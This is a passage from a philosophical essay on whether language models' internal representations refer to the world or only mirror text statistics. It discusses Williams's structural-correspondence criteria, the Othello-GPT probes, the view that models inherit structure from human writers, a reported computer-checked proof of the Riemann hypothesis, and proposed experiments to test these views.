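This rules out the coconuts, but not every rival. The hours on a clock face also form a cycle of twelve under a natural relation. Even if we know the circle stands for the months, a perfectly regular circle can be matched to them in 24 ways, because January could be at any of the twelve points and the year could run in either direction. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* identifies a reading of Newman on which knowledge of structure is far from trivial but still leaves open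 which objects stand in the relations.

Actual representations are less regular and have many more connections. If "ski" lies close to one side of the circle of months, that side is probably winter. Each further relation rules out some of the remaining matches, so aligning a whole vocabulary can succeed where aligning the twelve months alone would not. How much ambiguity remains has to be tested for each model.

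Some philosophers think that reference doesn't depend on internal structure. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises an argument that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived it, because they belong to a community with a history of using the name. On this argument, language models may inherit reference in the same way. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* replies that reference requires intentions which models can't plausibly have, and that deferring to other speakers can't replace those intentions. Probes and interventions can't settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept the same description of the network.

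### Poland, or sentences about Poland?

A model's match with the world could also be a side effect of its match with word statistics. *Recent advances in natural language processing*, a LessWrong post, argues that "models are transitive", so a good model of how words relate is implicitly a model of the world that the words describe. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, draws a more cautious conclusion from the same chain of matches. The network may use only the match between its activations and word statistics, and not the further match with the world.

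According to Williams, a structure represents something only if the system's processing responds to the structure and the match between the two helps explain the system's success. For example, neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to mirror some pattern outside the brain. The shades wouldn't represent that pattern, because nothing in the brain responds to them.

Language models show some signs of meeting the first requirement. Williams cites an experiment by Merullo and colleagues in which a model answered questions about capitals. Certain layers turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular list of numbers to the activations. Adding the same list when the model was about to answer "China" produced "Beijing". The edit had no effect in 37% of cases, so this addition is only part of how the model answers.

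The second requirement depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but would still correctly predict what people write. Pretraining rewards probable continuations, which favours describing the model's task as text prediction. Later training on human preferences uses a different signal and may support a different description. Williams concludes that text-only models might represent the real world, but researchers would have to show this case by case.

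Models tend to follow the text when it doesn't match the world. Truth probes mostly classified the implanted claim about Roman concrete as true, and they gave similar results for Frodo's journey and a fact of chemistry. But a Polish villager who hasn't heard the news would also say "Warsaw" because her belief about Poland is outdated, and nobody would conclude that her belief was about sentences. A model that follows the text into error may likewise be representing the world, but incorrectly.

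It is also hard to separate the text from the world in Othello. The network represents the colour of the disc on D5, although that colour appears nowhere in the transcript. If "the structure of the text" includes the colour, little of the game's structure falls outside it. Poland is different, because much about it is never written down.

In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz goes further, arguing that language itself works by generating suitable continuations rather than by pointing to reality. This would apply to people as much as to models. But it doesn't explain why newspapers mention Memphis more often with Nashville than with Chicago. The obvious explanation is where the cities are.

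### Structure that people put there

One can also restate the view to accept that models contain structure that matches the world, but credit that structure to the human writers who sorted the world into cities, months and causes, so that the model only inherits the result. Piantadosi and Hill use the same fact in the models' favour, arguing that text contains clues to human concepts because those concepts produced it, just as the moon's movements contain clues to gravity because gravity produced them.

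Gomes and Shyam add that most human knowledge is second-hand too. They argue that established knowledge can serve as evidence for further knowledge as well as direct experience can. A historian who has never seen a Roman legion can work out from documents where one was stationed.

Whether a model has a representation does not depend on where the representation came from. Søgaard describes a chatbot whose final training happens to change none of its parameters, so it remains identical to the original model. The two have different histories, but every probe and every edit would give the same result on both. He also describes two models that are trained on the same text from different random starting points and end up with different internal workings. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one relies on the word "slams" and the other on "Benny". Søgaard uses these cases against theories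 that locate meaning entirely in a model's history, and they are even more effective against judging internal representations by their origin.

Inheritance from human writers also fails to explain some of the evidence. A program generated Othello-GPT's random games, so no person had described the positions in them. Saying that the model inherited the structure from the rules of Othello makes "inherited" mean "learned from data", which is the broad statistical reading again. Balcells and colleagues designed new hidden Markov models, and pretrained language models formed approximate belief states for those too. The language models may have inherited a general skill at finding such structure, but not the particular structures they found.

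Origin does affect what we should expect from a model when writers are wrong about a subject or haven't written about it. On a stronger version of the inheritance view, a model can rearrange what people have written but can't go beyond it.

### What computer-checked proofs add

In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified the proof as correct.

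No one had a proof before, so Claude can't have retrieved one. Its proof can be called a rearrangement of known mathematics, as can most proofs. Rearrangement in this sense isn't much of a limitation, since it includes a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years.

The proof shows much less about what happened inside the model. Blind search could not have found it, because there are too many possible proofs to try. A large collection of narrow, unreliable rules is harder to exclude, because a checker can reject bad steps until good ones remain. Lean guarantees that the finished proof is correct, however many attempts failed first. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge also guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. To find out which internal variables a model used, researchers would have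 to examine and edit its activations while it was proving something.

The result also cannot refute Bender and Koller's argument, which concerns systems trained only to predict strings, because current models learn from rewards for correct answers as well. The octopus's ignorance of what words refer to would matter least in mathematics, because nobody has seen a prime number and mathematical concepts may get all their meaning from their relations to each other.

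### Making the restated view testable

A restated view is testable only if its defenders name in advance something that models will lack or get wrong, and that rival views predict they will have or get right. Defenders of the local-rules reading can do this if they list the cues on which a model relies. The models that looked only one digit ahead when carrying made the errors this reading predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition neurons for months, hours and ordinary sums, and editing them affects more than one kind of question, which counts against the reading.

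Testing the view that models represent only text requires training data in which most sentences disagree with the facts. Researchers could write documents about an invented country in which most sentences name the old capital, while scattered details imply that the government has moved, such as parliament meeting in another city and new ambassadors presenting their credentials there. A model that tracks only what people usually say should keep the old capital and store the details separately, whereas one that tracks the state of affairs should update its representation of the capital. Its answers to questions that none of the documents address, such as where a new embassy would probably open, should then change too. Slocum and colleagues' experiment offers tentative evidence for the second outcome, since false claims were harder to implant when they contradicted basic knowledge.

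A defender of the inheritance view could predict that models will form no usable representation of a variable that no writer has described. Results on newly designed hidden Markov models already count against that prediction, although the language models made imperfect use of the representations they formed. The defender could instead claim only that models lack intentions or contact with the things they write about. That may be correct, but it doesn't predict the results of probing or editing a model.
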